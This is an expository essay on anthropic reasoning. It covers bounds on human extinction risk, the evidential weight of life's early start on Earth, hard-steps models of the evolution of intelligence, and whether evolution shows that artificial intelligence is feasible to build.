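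With a fixed waiting time, by contrast, observerhood takes exactly 200,000 years, so every species that reaches it has survived that long, and on this method the track record provides no information about the risk. Models with very many steps, or a very steep increase, come close to the same result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find all these models implausible because they make early observers almost impossible. At an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, the probability of surviving for 200,000 years is about one in 500 million (the paper puts it at one in 200 million). They argue that anyone who accepts luck on that scale should also allow for the luck of developing science early. Some archaeological evidence suggests that the timing could vary. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years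 ago.

Thomas thinks they need not have worried even about the fixed waiting time. Our species' survival long enough to produce observers is evidence of a low extinction rate, since a high rate would probably have prevented it. If we include that evidence, we multiply the original probability, e^(−μt), by a factor that doesn't depend on μ, so the original limits return. People who treat survival as evidence can therefore accept the bound as it stands, and others can accept something close to it unless they believe in a nearly fixed waiting time.

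Other species and other disasters provide a check that doesn't depend on this dispute. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for the median extinction rate of mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, which gives any one species a yearly chance of about 1 in 560,000. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across strike about once every 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million. One estimate has supervolcanoes erupting every 17,000 years, which would exceed the limit of 1 in 87,000 per year if each eruption ended humanity. But people in South Africa appear to have thrived before and after the Toba eruption, and most great apes show no collapse in numbers at the time. If humans had survived Toba only by extraordinary luck, we would expect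 other species to have suffered badly.

The bound applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen since our ancestors faced them. Their long survival without nuclear weapons is no evidence that such weapons are safe. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. By that estimate, if one such war in a thousand would have caused human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious bound on the risk from all natural causes combined.

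## What life's early start on Earth shows

Earth had life within its first billion years or so, and perhaps within its first few hundred million. Many scientists have taken this as a sign that abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, is easy. If it usually took hundreds of billions of years, it would be unlikely to have happened here so soon. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) quotes a commentary that concluded from a fossil find that life "is not a fussy, reluctant and unlikely thing."

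However, evolution then took about 4 billion years to produce observers who could date fossils. If it always takes about that long, a planet of Earth's age where life began late has no such observers yet. Any observers on a planet that old will therefore find that life began early there, even if life hardly ever begins at all.

### How early life began

Kipping counts time from 4.404 billion years ago. Zircons, crystals that can outlast the rock they formed in, show that Earth had liquid water by then. Older evidence for life is weaker.

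| Evidence of life | Age in billions of years | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Western Australia | 3.465 | Some researchers dispute that they were cells |
| Layered mounds in Greenland | 3.7 | Heat and pressure have deformed the rock |
| Carbon inside a zircon | 4.1 | Non-biological processes can give the same isotope ratio |
| Genetic dating of a common ancestor | 4.2 | The date depends on a model and its calibration |

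Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, finds abundant signs of life from about 3.5 billion years ago and only tenuous ones before that. *On the nature of the earliest known lifeforms* reports that even the Australian microfossils are disputed. *Pioneers of Origin of Life Studies* notes that fossils give only a minimum age for life.

The last date in the table comes from Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*. This ancestor, LUCA, is the most recent organism from which all living cells descend. Moody and colleagues used genes that had duplicated before LUCA lived. Both copies were passed down through the same later splits between species, so each fossil date can calibrate the rate of genetic change twice. They put LUCA at 4.2 billion years ago, with a 95% interval from 4.09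 to 4.33 billion. They also infer that it had about 2,600 proteins and lived among other organisms, so life must have begun earlier.

One study uses the collision that formed the Moon as the upper limit on the age of the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), because the collision would have sterilised the planet. The study dates the collision to 4.51 billion years ago, but Westall cites a recent estimate of 4.36 billion. The later date would leave very little time between the collision and LUCA, and it is hard to reconcile with zircons that suggest there were oceans before then.

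### A constant rate and a deadline

Spiegel and Turner (2012), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, use a simple model. On a suitable but lifeless planet, life has a constant chance λ of starting per billion years, so the average wait is 1/λ. The probability that it starts within t billion years is

1 − e^(−λt).

The analysis then includes a deadline, the latest time life could have started and still produced observers by now. In the optimistic case, life appeared within 0.2 billion years of Earth becoming habitable, and the deadline was 3 billion years. The table compares a fast rate, λ = 100, with a slow one, λ = 0.001.

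| | Fast rate | Slow rate | Likelihood ratio, fast over slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life starts before the deadline | 1 | 0.003 | 334 |
| It starts in the first 0.2 billion years, given that it meets the deadline | 1 | 0.067 | 15 |
| Both | 1 | 0.0002 | 5,000 |

The naive argument uses the bottom row. Spiegel and Turner use the middle row because they argue that we could only have found ourselves on a planet that met the deadline. This reduces the strength of the evidence from 5,000:1 to 15:1.

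The gap widens for even slower rates. With a λ of one in a billion, the odds in favour of the fast rate would be 5 billion to 1 in the bottom row, but still only 15 to 1 in the middle row. If life is rare and starts before the deadline, it is about equally likely to start at any time in those 3 billion years. The chance of it starting in the first 0.2 billion is therefore 0.2/3, or one in 15, however rare life is.

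The ratio also depends heavily on the dates. If life took up to 0.8 billion years to appear and had to start within 0.9 billion, the ratio is 1.1, and the early start provides almost no evidence. If life appeared within 10 million years and had 3 billion years available, the ratio is 300, but Spiegel and Turner stress that no direct evidence supports such an early date.

### How far the prior drives the answer

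In 2002 the astronomers Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis used life's early start to argue, with 95% confidence, that the probability of life arising on an Earth-like planet is above 13%. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, traced this result to their prior, which treated every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This prior makes a value between 0 and 0.02 no more likely than one between 0.49 and 0.51, and it almost rules out values as low as one in a million before anyone looks at the evidence, even though it may sound neutral.

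Brewer assumed that life began 250 million years after Earth became suitable, that 4.3 billion years have passed since then, and that life had to begin before the present. He spread his prior evenly over orders of magnitude, so that an average wait for life to begin of 1 to 10 billion years was as likely as one of 10 to 100 billion. An average wait of about 250 million years fits the data best, but by his formula it makes the data only about six times as probable as an endlessly long wait does. Because he set no upper limit on the wait, he could not calculate a probability that life is common. He concluded that the early start favours easy abiogenesis but is compatible with Earth being the only place where life ever began.

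Spiegel and Turner compared three priors, using their optimistic dates and rates from 0.001 to 1,000 per billion years. If every rate is equally likely, we start out 99.9% sure that the average wait is under a billion years. If every average wait is equally likely, we start out 99.9% sure that it is longer. The early start barely changes either opinion. They preferred Brewer's kind of prior, which is even over orders of magnitude, but the answer then depends on the lowest rate it allows. Their formula gives these results:

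| Lowest rate allowed, per billion years | Roughly how common life would be at that rate | Chance that the average wait exceeds a billion years, before the evidence | The same chance after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Once per 200 stars | 50% | 9% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | Once in our galaxy | 79% | 24% |
| 10⁻²² | Once in the observable universe | 88% | 38% |

(Spiegel and Turner themselves report 12% for the first case.) Nobody knows which lower limit is right, because no theory of abiogenesis is good enough to supply one.

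Their model also assumes that λ is the same on every Earth-like planet. If it varies, observers are more likely to live where it is high, so Earth's history would make life seem to start more easily than it does on an average planet.

### Kipping's odds

Spiegel and Turner tried fixed values for the time that evolution needs to produce observers. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated that time as a second unknown, with its own constant rate. He assumed that Earth's habitable window for intelligent life lasts 5.304 billion years and ends about 0.9 billion years from now, when the warming Sun will have made plant life impossible. He set the delay before the first evidence of life at either 0.939 billion years, based on the Australian microfossils, or 0.304 billion years, based on the carbon in the zircon.

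He compared two extremes, in which life starts either very quickly or very slowly. If life and intelligence are both slow, every pair of dates that fits in the window is equally likely. An early start leaves more room for intelligence, so more of these pairs have one, and an early start is about twice as likely as it would be without that requirement. The odds in favour of a quick start are then about

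T / 2t,

where T is the length of the window and t is the delay before the first evidence of life. This gives 2.8 to 1 with the microfossils and 8.7 to 1 with the zircon. If intelligence tends to evolve faster, the odds are higher, so Kipping calls these figures minimum odds.

For calculations that need a prior, he imagined rerunning Earth's history many times and considered the fraction of runs in which life would appear. He preferred a Jeffreys prior, which gives extra weight to fractions close to 0 or 1. With this prior, and allowing for uncertainty about how fast intelligence evolves, the odds are 3.1 or 9.5 to 1. He also found odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again.

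Kipping describes his approach as objective, but this prior gives odds of about 1,600 to 1 against life appearing in fewer than one run in a million. Someone who suspects that life needs an extraordinary chemical accident has no reason to accept those odds. The minimum odds don't depend on this prior, but one still has to combine them with an opinion about the two extremes. A chemist who began at 1,000 to 1 against a quick start would end at about 115 to 1 against it, even with the zircon date.

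In 2025, Kipping replaced these dates with LUCA's. The delay falls to about 0.2 billion years and the odds rise to 13 to 1, which is above the threshold of 10 to 1 that statisticians often use for "strong" evidence. He tested this result against other assumptions:

- If Earth stays habitable for another 1.8 billion years instead of 0.9 billion, the odds are 15 to 1.
- Whatever the length of the window, they never fall below 11 to 1.
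- If an earlier civilisation arose 350 million years ago and left no trace, they are at least 10.4 to 1.
- If life began on Mars and then travelled to Earth, they are 9 to 1 with the shorter window and 10.5 to 1 with the longer one.

Kipping acknowledges that LUCA's date may be wrong. Moody and colleagues also give a wider range for it, from 3.94 to 4.52 billion years ago, and a date of 3.94 billion would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1. Both of Kipping's papers also treat the evolution of intelligence as a single chance event, which is a less obvious weakness. If intelligence needed several slow steps, observers would be even more likely to find that life on their planet began early. Repeating his calculation with four slow steps after the origin of life gives about 5 to 1 instead of 13 to 1. The evidence still favours a quick start, but calling it "strong" seems too generous.

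### Whether life's existence here counts

All these calculations take as given that life began on Earth in time to produce us, an approach the physicist Brandon Carter argued for in 1983. As set out in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire 2025), his argument has the same form as Sober's objection to the design argument. We were bound to find life on our own planet whether abiogenesis is easy or hard, so the likelihood of finding it is 1 in both cases, and we can't infer from life's existence here how easily it starts.

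Whitmire objects that Carter has run into the problem of old evidence, which also arose with fine-tuning. He proposes using the probability, before life began, that it would arise on Earth. At that time, Earth was an ordinary member of the class of lifeless Earth-like planets.

He then argues that abiogenesis should typically take either far less time than a planet stays habitable or far more, so only these two hypotheses need comparing. The time abiogenesis takes depends on chemistry, while the time a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star, so there is no reason for the two to be similar. He illustrates this with radioactive isotopes, of which only 38 in about 3,000 have half-lives within a factor of ten of Earth's year. If abiogenesis is quick, life on Earth was almost certain, and if it is slow, the probability of life here was below one in ten. With equal priors, the probability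 that abiogenesis is quick is above 0.91.

Whitmire also compares the origin of life to a person's conception. Suppose a couple has an 85% chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it. If you thought beforehand that your parents were equally likely to have used it or not, your existence makes it about 99% likely that they did not. This inference is sound, as is the one in Kotzen's case of the egg in the laboratory.

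But Whitmire also applies this reasoning to whether conception is easy for humans in general. Suppose there are a million couples, and either all of them have an 85% chance of conceiving or all of them have a 1% chance. There will be about 850,000 children in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Either way, some children will exist, and each will find that their own parents conceived. A reporter who had decided to interview one child, whoever it turned out to be, would learn nothing about the chance of conception from finding one, but a child who thinks "I might never have existed" can claim odds of 85 to 1 that conception is easy.

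Carter's conclusion doesn't depend on mistaking evidence we already have for evidence that was certain to arise. A defender can evaluate every probability from before life began and still say that, with enough planets, someone was bound to ask this question. Whitmire must also claim that our evidence is that life exists on this planet in particular, or that we in particular exist.

That claim implies that we could be almost certain life is common without looking at any other planet, though he doesn't pursue this. However many planets there were, his method would count our existence as evidence of 10²⁰ to 1 against the hypothesis that life has one chance in 10²⁰ of starting on any given planet.

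### Existing and being selected

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) try to avoid this result with full indexical conditioning, which they adapted from the full non-indexical conditioning Radford Neal proposed in 2006. Under Neal's rule, an observer, Alice, describes herself in complete detail, including her memories. Her evidence is that someone who fits this description exists somewhere.

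Alice is more likely to exist if more planets are inhabited, so under both Neal's rule and SIA, her existence favours hypotheses with more life. If her prior for how often life arises is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, she can become 99.9% sure, without ever observing the sky, that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

Brewer and colleagues include a second factor, the probability that Alice would be the one selected if someone drew an observer at random:

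P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected | Alice exists).

They illustrate the rule with Alice's birth in Wales. Suppose the only countries are Wales and the United States, and each Welsh person has the same tiny chance ε of matching Alice's description. The chance that she exists is ε times the Welsh population, and the chance of selecting her is 1 divided by the two countries' combined population. The product is proportional to the Welsh share of the total. If Alice has no other information and thinks every share is equally likely, her birth raises the probability that Wales is the larger country from 1/2 to 3/4. Her birth is not direct evidence about how many people there are altogether.

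The two factors offset each other in the same way for life in the universe. More observers make it more likely that Alice exists but less likely that she is the one selected. This leaves a constant times the probability that the universe contains at least one observer.

For the early start, Brewer and colleagues suppose that there are N habitable planets, each with a window of T billion years. Life on Alice's planet began at time t_a, and the present is t_now. The likelihood of a rate λ is proportional to the product of three factors:

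| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−NλT) | The chance that life starts on at least one planet |
| (1 − e^(−λt_now)) / (1 − e^(−λT)) | Of the planets where life ever starts, the share where it has started by now |
| λe^(−λt_a) / (1 − e^(−λt_now)) | How probable a start at t_a is, given that life has started by now |

Suppose life began after 0.5 billion years, the present is at 4.5 billion and the window is 10 billion. The third factor favours the best-fitting rate, about 2 per billion years, over a very slow one by 3.3 to 1. The second favours it by 2.2 to 1, so together they favour it by about 7 to 1. The first makes little difference unless the rate λ is so low that all N planets would probably have stayed lifeless. Brewer's 2008 paper used only the third factor, and a simplified version of Kipping's model uses the second and third, so their formulas are compatible but condition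 on different amounts of information.

This model assumes that every planet with life has the same number of observers, whenever its life began, which Brewer and colleagues concede may be unrealistic. If planets where life starts late tend to have fewer observers, most observers will find an early start even when λ is low, and the 7 to 1 ratio will shrink. Spiegel and Turner built their model around that effect.

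A follower of Carter can also accept conclusions that use only the first factor. In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) endorse Whitmire's objection and then calculate a lower limit on n, the expected number of communicating civilisations in the observable universe. The probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−n), which is below 5% if n is below 0.051, so they rule out those values at 95% confidence. But their limit uses only the fact that somebody exists somewhere, so it doesn't need Whitmire's stronger claim that life on this particular planet is evidence.

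The choice between these rules matters more here than it did for volcanoes. A planet that dies in an eruption has had inhabitants, so under SSA we might have been among them, and most of the evidence from survival remains. A planet where life never starts has no inhabitants, so any rule that treats us as drawn from the observers who actually exist ignores such planets, however many there are. SIA and Neal's rule instead give full weight to their lack of observers. Thomas's Martian example can't resolve this, because Jill could have watched an Earth that stayed lifeless only if life had already begun on Mars.

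Both sides can accept that life is probable enough that we shouldn't expect an empty universe, and that its early start on Earth is modest evidence that it arises at a fast rate. Whether our existence adds much more evidence depends on how to reason about observers, a dispute that better fossils cannot resolve.

### Why a second origin would be better evidence

If Jill existed and her ancestors were not related to ours, the two planets together would be much better evidence than either planet's early start. Spiegel and Turner point out that our existence guarantees that we find life on our own planet, but not that life began twice in our galaxy. Evidence of a second origin could come from Mars, a planet around another star, or microbes on Earth with a separate ancestry.

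Suppose researchers found that life had begun independently on Mars within half a billion years of the planet becoming habitable. We could have existed without it, so nobody would need to condition on it. The likelihood for Earth would simply be multiplied by

1 − e^(−0.5λ).

For a λ of 0.001, this is about 0.0005, so the discovery would favour a fast rate over this one by 2,000 to 1. For a λ of one in a million, the ratio would be 2 million to 1. Better dates for life on Earth can't provide evidence this strong. Even proof that life began here within 10 million years would favour a fast rate by only 300 to 1, as in Spiegel and Turner's most extreme case, and that ratio would be the same against every slow rate, including one that makes Earth unique.

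Life on Mars would also make the prior much less important. With Spiegel and Turner's optimistic dates for Earth, the probability that the average wait for life exceeds a billion years would fall to about 1%, whether the lowest rate allowed was 10⁻³ or 10⁻²². With the evidence from Earth alone, that probability is 9% for the first limit and 38% for the second.

These figures assume that λ is the same on both planets, that neither seeded the other, and that researchers chose Mars in advance. If astronomers instead checked 1,000 similar planets and announced only that at least one had life, a λ of 0.001 would give them a 39% chance of finding life, and the ratio of 2,000 would fall to about 2.5. If they also reported that the other 999 were lifeless, the whole survey would be overwhelming evidence against a fast rate.

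## Hard steps on the way to intelligence

Life may have started on Earth within a few hundred million years, but evolution then took about 4 billion more to produce intelligent observers. Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this long wait is a sign that intelligent life is very rare.

### The age of the Earth and the life of the Sun

The Sun burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years, and intelligent observers appeared on Earth roughly halfway through. The Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics, while the time intelligence takes to evolve depends on mutation and natural selection, so there is no obvious reason for them to be within a factor of two of each other. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024), Carter considered three possibilities for the average time evolution would need to produce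 intelligence if a planet stayed habitable forever.

If the average time for intelligent life to appear is much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth. With a constant rate and an average wait of 100 million years, for example, the chance of still waiting after 4.5 billion years is e⁻⁴⁵, or about 3 in 10²⁰. If the average is close to the Sun's lifetime, our arrival time is unsurprising, but the match between the biological and astrophysical timescales is a coincidence. If the average is far longer, most stars will burn out before intelligent life appears around them. Where it does appear, it must do so before the star burns out, so observers will usually find, as we do, that it took a time similar to their star's lifetime.

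Carter chose the third possibility because it requires no coincidence. How strongly this favors it over the second depends on the prior for the average time. If the average time is equally likely to fall in any of 20 powers of ten, there is only one chance in ten that it is within a factor of ten of the Sun's lifetime. Someone with a narrower prior has less reason to agree with Carter.

### Why the hardest step takes no longer than the others

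Carter supposed that evolution had to pass through several steps to reach intelligence and that some of them were hard, meaning that their average waiting time is much longer than the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with only a dozen, when the chance is about one in four.

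Suppose intelligence needs one step, that planets stay habitable for 5 billion years, and that we look only at planets where the step happened in time.

| Average wait with unlimited time (billions of years) | Share of planets that succeed | Average time taken on those planets (billions of years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly all | 0.1 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.97 |
| 5 | 63% | 2.1 |
| 50 | 10% | 2.5 |
| 5,000,000 | 1 in a million | 2.5 |

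The time an easy step took is a fair guide to how long it usually takes. When a step is hard, the planets that complete it within a 5-billion-year window take about 2.5 billion years on average, whether one planet in ten succeeds or one in a million.

For several steps, let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be their rates, and x₁, x₂ and so on the dates when they happen. No step can happen until the one before it is complete. The probability density for a set of dates is

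λ₁e^(−λ₁x₁) × λ₂e^(−λ₂(x₂−x₁)) × … × λₙe^(−λₙ(xₙ−xₙ₋₁)).

If every step is hard, the rates are so small that all the exponential terms are close to 1 for any dates within the window T. The density is then about λ₁λ₂…λₙ, which is the same for every set of dates in the right order. Among planets that finish in time, the dates are therefore spread as if someone had picked n moments at random from the window and numbered them from earliest to latest. These moments divide the window into n + 1 gaps, including the one between the last step and the end. No gap tends to be longer than any other, so each has an average length of

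T / (n + 1).

The rates affect only the chance that a planet finishes at all, which is about λ₁λ₂…λₙTⁿ / n!.

In one example, planets have 5 billion years to complete four steps in order. The average waits for the steps, in billions of years, are 50, 500, 50,000 and 5 million, so only about 4 planets in 10¹⁵ complete all four. On those planets, the steps occur on average after about 1, 2, 3 and 4 billion years, leaving 1 billion. The last step takes about as long as the first on these planets, even though its average wait across all planets is 100,000 times as long.

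These are averages over many planets. The gaps on any one planet have a standard deviation of 0.8 billion years, and any given gap has a 15% chance of being shorter than 200 million years. An early origin of life is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that abiogenesis was not a hard step. We also cannot learn which hard step was the hardest by comparing how long they took, because we see only a history in which all of them occurred.

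### Counting the steps

The formula can also be used to estimate the number of hard steps from how much longer a planet will stay habitable. Carter first assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, which put our arrival near the middle of the habitable period and suggested one or two hard steps. He proposed the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain as candidates.

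The economist Robin Hanson applied the same reasoning to a longer series of transitions in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998). He showed that the durations of all the hard steps and the time remaining until Earth can no longer support simple life should have similar distributions, so life's early appearance need not mean that it started easily. He later called the equal durations a "non-intuitive result" in a blog post, *New Hard Steps Results*.

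By then, climate models had suggested that the brightening Sun would make Earth too hot in about 1 billion years, rather than 5 billion. Carter accordingly shortened the window to about 6 billion years in 2007 and raised his estimate to between four and eight steps. Using the palaeontologist William Schopf's reading of the fossil record, he suggested these six:

| Step | Carter's date (billions of years ago) |
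|---|---|
| Origin of life | too early to date |
| Cyanobacteria, which photosynthesise | 3.5 |
| Eukaryotes, whose cells have nuclei | at least 1.8, perhaps 2.5 |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.2 |
| Large multicellular animals | 0.6 |
| Human civilisation | now |

With six steps in 6 billion years, the average gap should be 0.86 billion years, and the dated gaps on Carter's list average about 0.8 billion. The origin of life is the least certain step on the list, because it may have happened too quickly on Earth to fit the pattern. Carter would either drop it, leaving five steps, or suppose that life began on Mars, where it would have had several hundred million more years to arise, and reached Earth on meteorites. Watson (2008) extended Carter's model to give a probability distribution for the date of each step, and his best guess was four steps.

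The time remaining is weak evidence for any of these numbers. If we are five-sixths of the way through the window, the probability density of completing n hard steps now is proportional to n(5/6)ⁿ⁻¹. Five and six steps fit equally well, but are favoured over two by only 1.4 to 1 and over twelve by 1.5 to 1. The end date is also uncertain. Mills and colleagues cite estimates that the biosphere, or at least its land plants, will last another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, and Carter says that two steps would be a better guess if the figure is 2 billion or more.

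### How rare intelligence might be

Carter's method assumes that the steps were hard and estimates how many there were. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues instead chose the steps in advance and estimated how hard they were in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021). In their main four-step model, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain so for another billion years. Life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago and human intelligence roughly now. They left out multicellularity because it seems to have evolved more than 40 times.

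They spread their prior for each step's average wait evenly over orders of magnitude, from about the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide up to 10¹⁰ billion years. They calculated the probability of the dates given that every step was completed before Earth's window closed. The table shows their resulting confidence that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence in time.

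| Steps in the model | Before using the dates | After using them |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% |

With all four steps, the probability that intelligence has less than a one in 10²⁴ chance of arising on a given planet rises from 29% to 89%. The observable universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars, so we would probably be alone in it.

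The dates mostly rule out fast rates. A step that took over a billion years is unlikely to have an average wait of 100 million years. But as with the origin of life, the dates hardly distinguish slow rates from far slower ones, so the probability of extremely slow rates depends on the prior. If no step could have an average wait of more than about 40 billion years, the three-step model would give a 10% probability that intelligence has a better than one-in-ten chance of arising.

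Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a limit that low is unrealistic, because a step might need many independent features to come together by chance. If it needed 100 features, each with an even chance of being right, only about one combination in 10³⁰ would work. This is a good reason not to rule out enormous waits, but it doesn't show that any of the four steps worked this way. The conclusion that we are alone therefore depends heavily on the prior. It also requires rejecting SIA, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that SIA rules out the extremely slow rates.

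They also make a prediction about red dwarfs, small stars that typically last about a trillion years. The chance of completing n hard steps in a habitable period of length T grows as Tⁿ, so a planet that stayed habitable 200 times as long as Earth would be 1.6 billion times as likely to complete four of them. Most observers would then live around red dwarfs, so finding ourselves near a Sun-like star suggests that something makes red dwarf planets much less habitable, by a factor they put at over 10,000. But no star is yet more than about 14 billion years old, so the prediction treats us as typical of all observers who will ever live, which is the assumption behind the doomsday argument.

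### Waiting for oxygen

Carter found it hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, so he dismissed the possibility that intelligence evolves quickly. Mills and colleagues reply that Earth scientists can easily think of one. For most of Earth's history, there was too little oxygen for humans to survive.

The air had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago and reached roughly its present level only about 400 million years ago. Researchers estimate from the highest permanent settlements that people need 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live long term, and open fires need about 88%. By this measure, humans could have lived on Earth for only the last 9% of its history. Eukaryotes needed much less oxygen, at most 0.4% of today's level, but even that was probably unavailable for the first half of Earth's history.

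If the conditions for human life have existed for 0.4 billion years and will last for another billion, we arrived less than a third of the way through that period, and the coincidence Carter wanted to explain disappears. He had considered this objection in 2007 and answered that oxygen is a product of life, so its slow rise could be part of a hard step or a consequence of one. Mills and colleagues argue that once photosynthesis had evolved, oxygen may have needed only time to rise. In that case, a long delay would be normal and would not require luck.

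Mills and colleagues must also explain why the important transitions seem to have happened only once if they are to do without hard steps altogether. In the eight published lists of hard steps they compare, the most common candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and humans. Biologists usually take a single origin as a sign that a transition is improbable, unlike the evolution of image-forming eyes, which happened perhaps 40 times. Mills and colleagues suggest other explanations for single origins.

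A step may appear to have happened only once because earlier or parallel origins left no descendants. Biologists long thought that free-living photosynthetic bacteria had become permanent parts of a more complex cell only once, over a billion years ago, in the ancestors of plants and most algae. They then found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had separately acquired photosynthetic bacteria only about 100 million years ago. Its photosynthetic group has three known species, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If a group that small had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never know it had existed.

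The first success may also have prevented others. Cyanobacteria may have outcompeted any other microbes that were beginning to produce oxygen, and the oxygen they released destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. These explanations are plausible, but Mills and colleagues offer them as possibilities and don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their case seems strongest for animals, since at least four other lineages developed complex multicellular bodies, although none of those lineages has cells that can swallow other cells.

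In a reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any one transition might have had to wait for the right environment, but objects that this does not explain why the transitions are spread fairly evenly, with gaps similar to the time Earth has left. He also thinks we see no sign of civilisations spreading through space because very few planets ever produce one. He calls the combined obstacles to producing one the Great Filter. Without hard steps, some other obstacle would have to be very large, such as a planet's starting conditions or the development still needed to get from our stage to a visible civilisation.

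The even spacing is weaker evidence for the hard-steps model than it looks. Mills and colleagues find gaps of roughly 0.5 to 1.4 billion years between their five candidates. If we fix the dates of the first and last candidates and let the other three fall at random between them, as the model implies, all four gaps would be at least 0.5 billion years long only about 7% of the time. The spacing is therefore more regular than the model predicts. This may be because the candidates were chosen partly for their even spacing, which Hanson and Watson proposed as a criterion for identifying hard steps. If so, the spacing isn't independent evidence for the model.

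Other planets would provide a better test, as they would for the origin of life. If the origin of life was a hard step, signs of life should be rare in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If it was easy but oxygen-producing photosynthesis was hard, astronomers should find many planets with simple life and almost none with oxygen from photosynthesis. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen should be common on planets old enough to have accumulated it, and signs of technology should be common on even older planets. On Earth, biologists could look for evidence that any of the candidate steps originated more than once, and geologists could work out how much oxygen each step needed and when that much became available.

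Oxygen may explain why intelligence evolved late without making intelligence likely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen had risen, and intelligence could not evolve before land vertebrates did. This made fast rates more probable, but over 60% of the probability remained on rates at which intelligence has less than one chance in 10¹² of evolving. With their broad prior, removing Carter's coincidence is not enough to suggest that intelligent life is common.

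### Whether evolution shows that engineers can build intelligence

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have used our evolutionary history to argue that human-level artificial intelligence is feasible. Blind evolution produced human intelligence, so the problem can't be extremely hard, and human engineers should be able to solve it before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this reasoning ignores a selection effect. (Engineers now have more direct evidence about machine intelligence than they did in 2012, but the inference from evolution raises the same problem.)

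Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. On the first, a smooth path leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. On the second, called Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces such intelligence. Whichever hypothesis is true, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet.

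The answer matters to anyone hoping to build intelligence by simulating evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating the neurons of a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of 2012 managed 10¹⁶. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by selecting only for intelligence, though nobody knows by how much. If Hard Intelligence is true, however, they might have to simulate a vast number of planets before intelligence evolved on one.

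Some possible hard steps don't matter to engineers. A computer runs on electricity, so its designers don't have to recreate the chemistry of living cells. If intelligent life is extremely rare because life or eukaryotes hardly ever arise, machine intelligence could still be fairly easy to build. The argument is weakened only if the hard part was something engineers would have to reproduce, such as neurons or the organisation of the human brain.

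Under SIA, our existence is evidence for the smooth path despite the selection effect. The smooth path leads to about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations like ours, so our existence favours it by that factor. Even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false. SIA doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because if it usually evolved quickly, few observers would find, as we do, that it had taken 4.5 billion years. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation.

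Under SSA, evolution's success on Earth doesn't favor either of the two hypotheses if the reference class contains only evolved intelligent beings. But the selection effect guarantees only that each necessary step happened once, among our own ancestors, not that anything similar evolved in other animals.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants, whose lines separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, are also very intelligent. Suppose one hypothesis gives a one-in-a-million chance that, starting from the worm, any animal outside our own line would become as clever as an octopus, and another makes this nearly certain. Finding such an animal favours the second hypothesis by about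 a million to one. Under SSA, too, this is strong evidence against the hypothesis that octopus-level intelligence was hard to reach from the worm.

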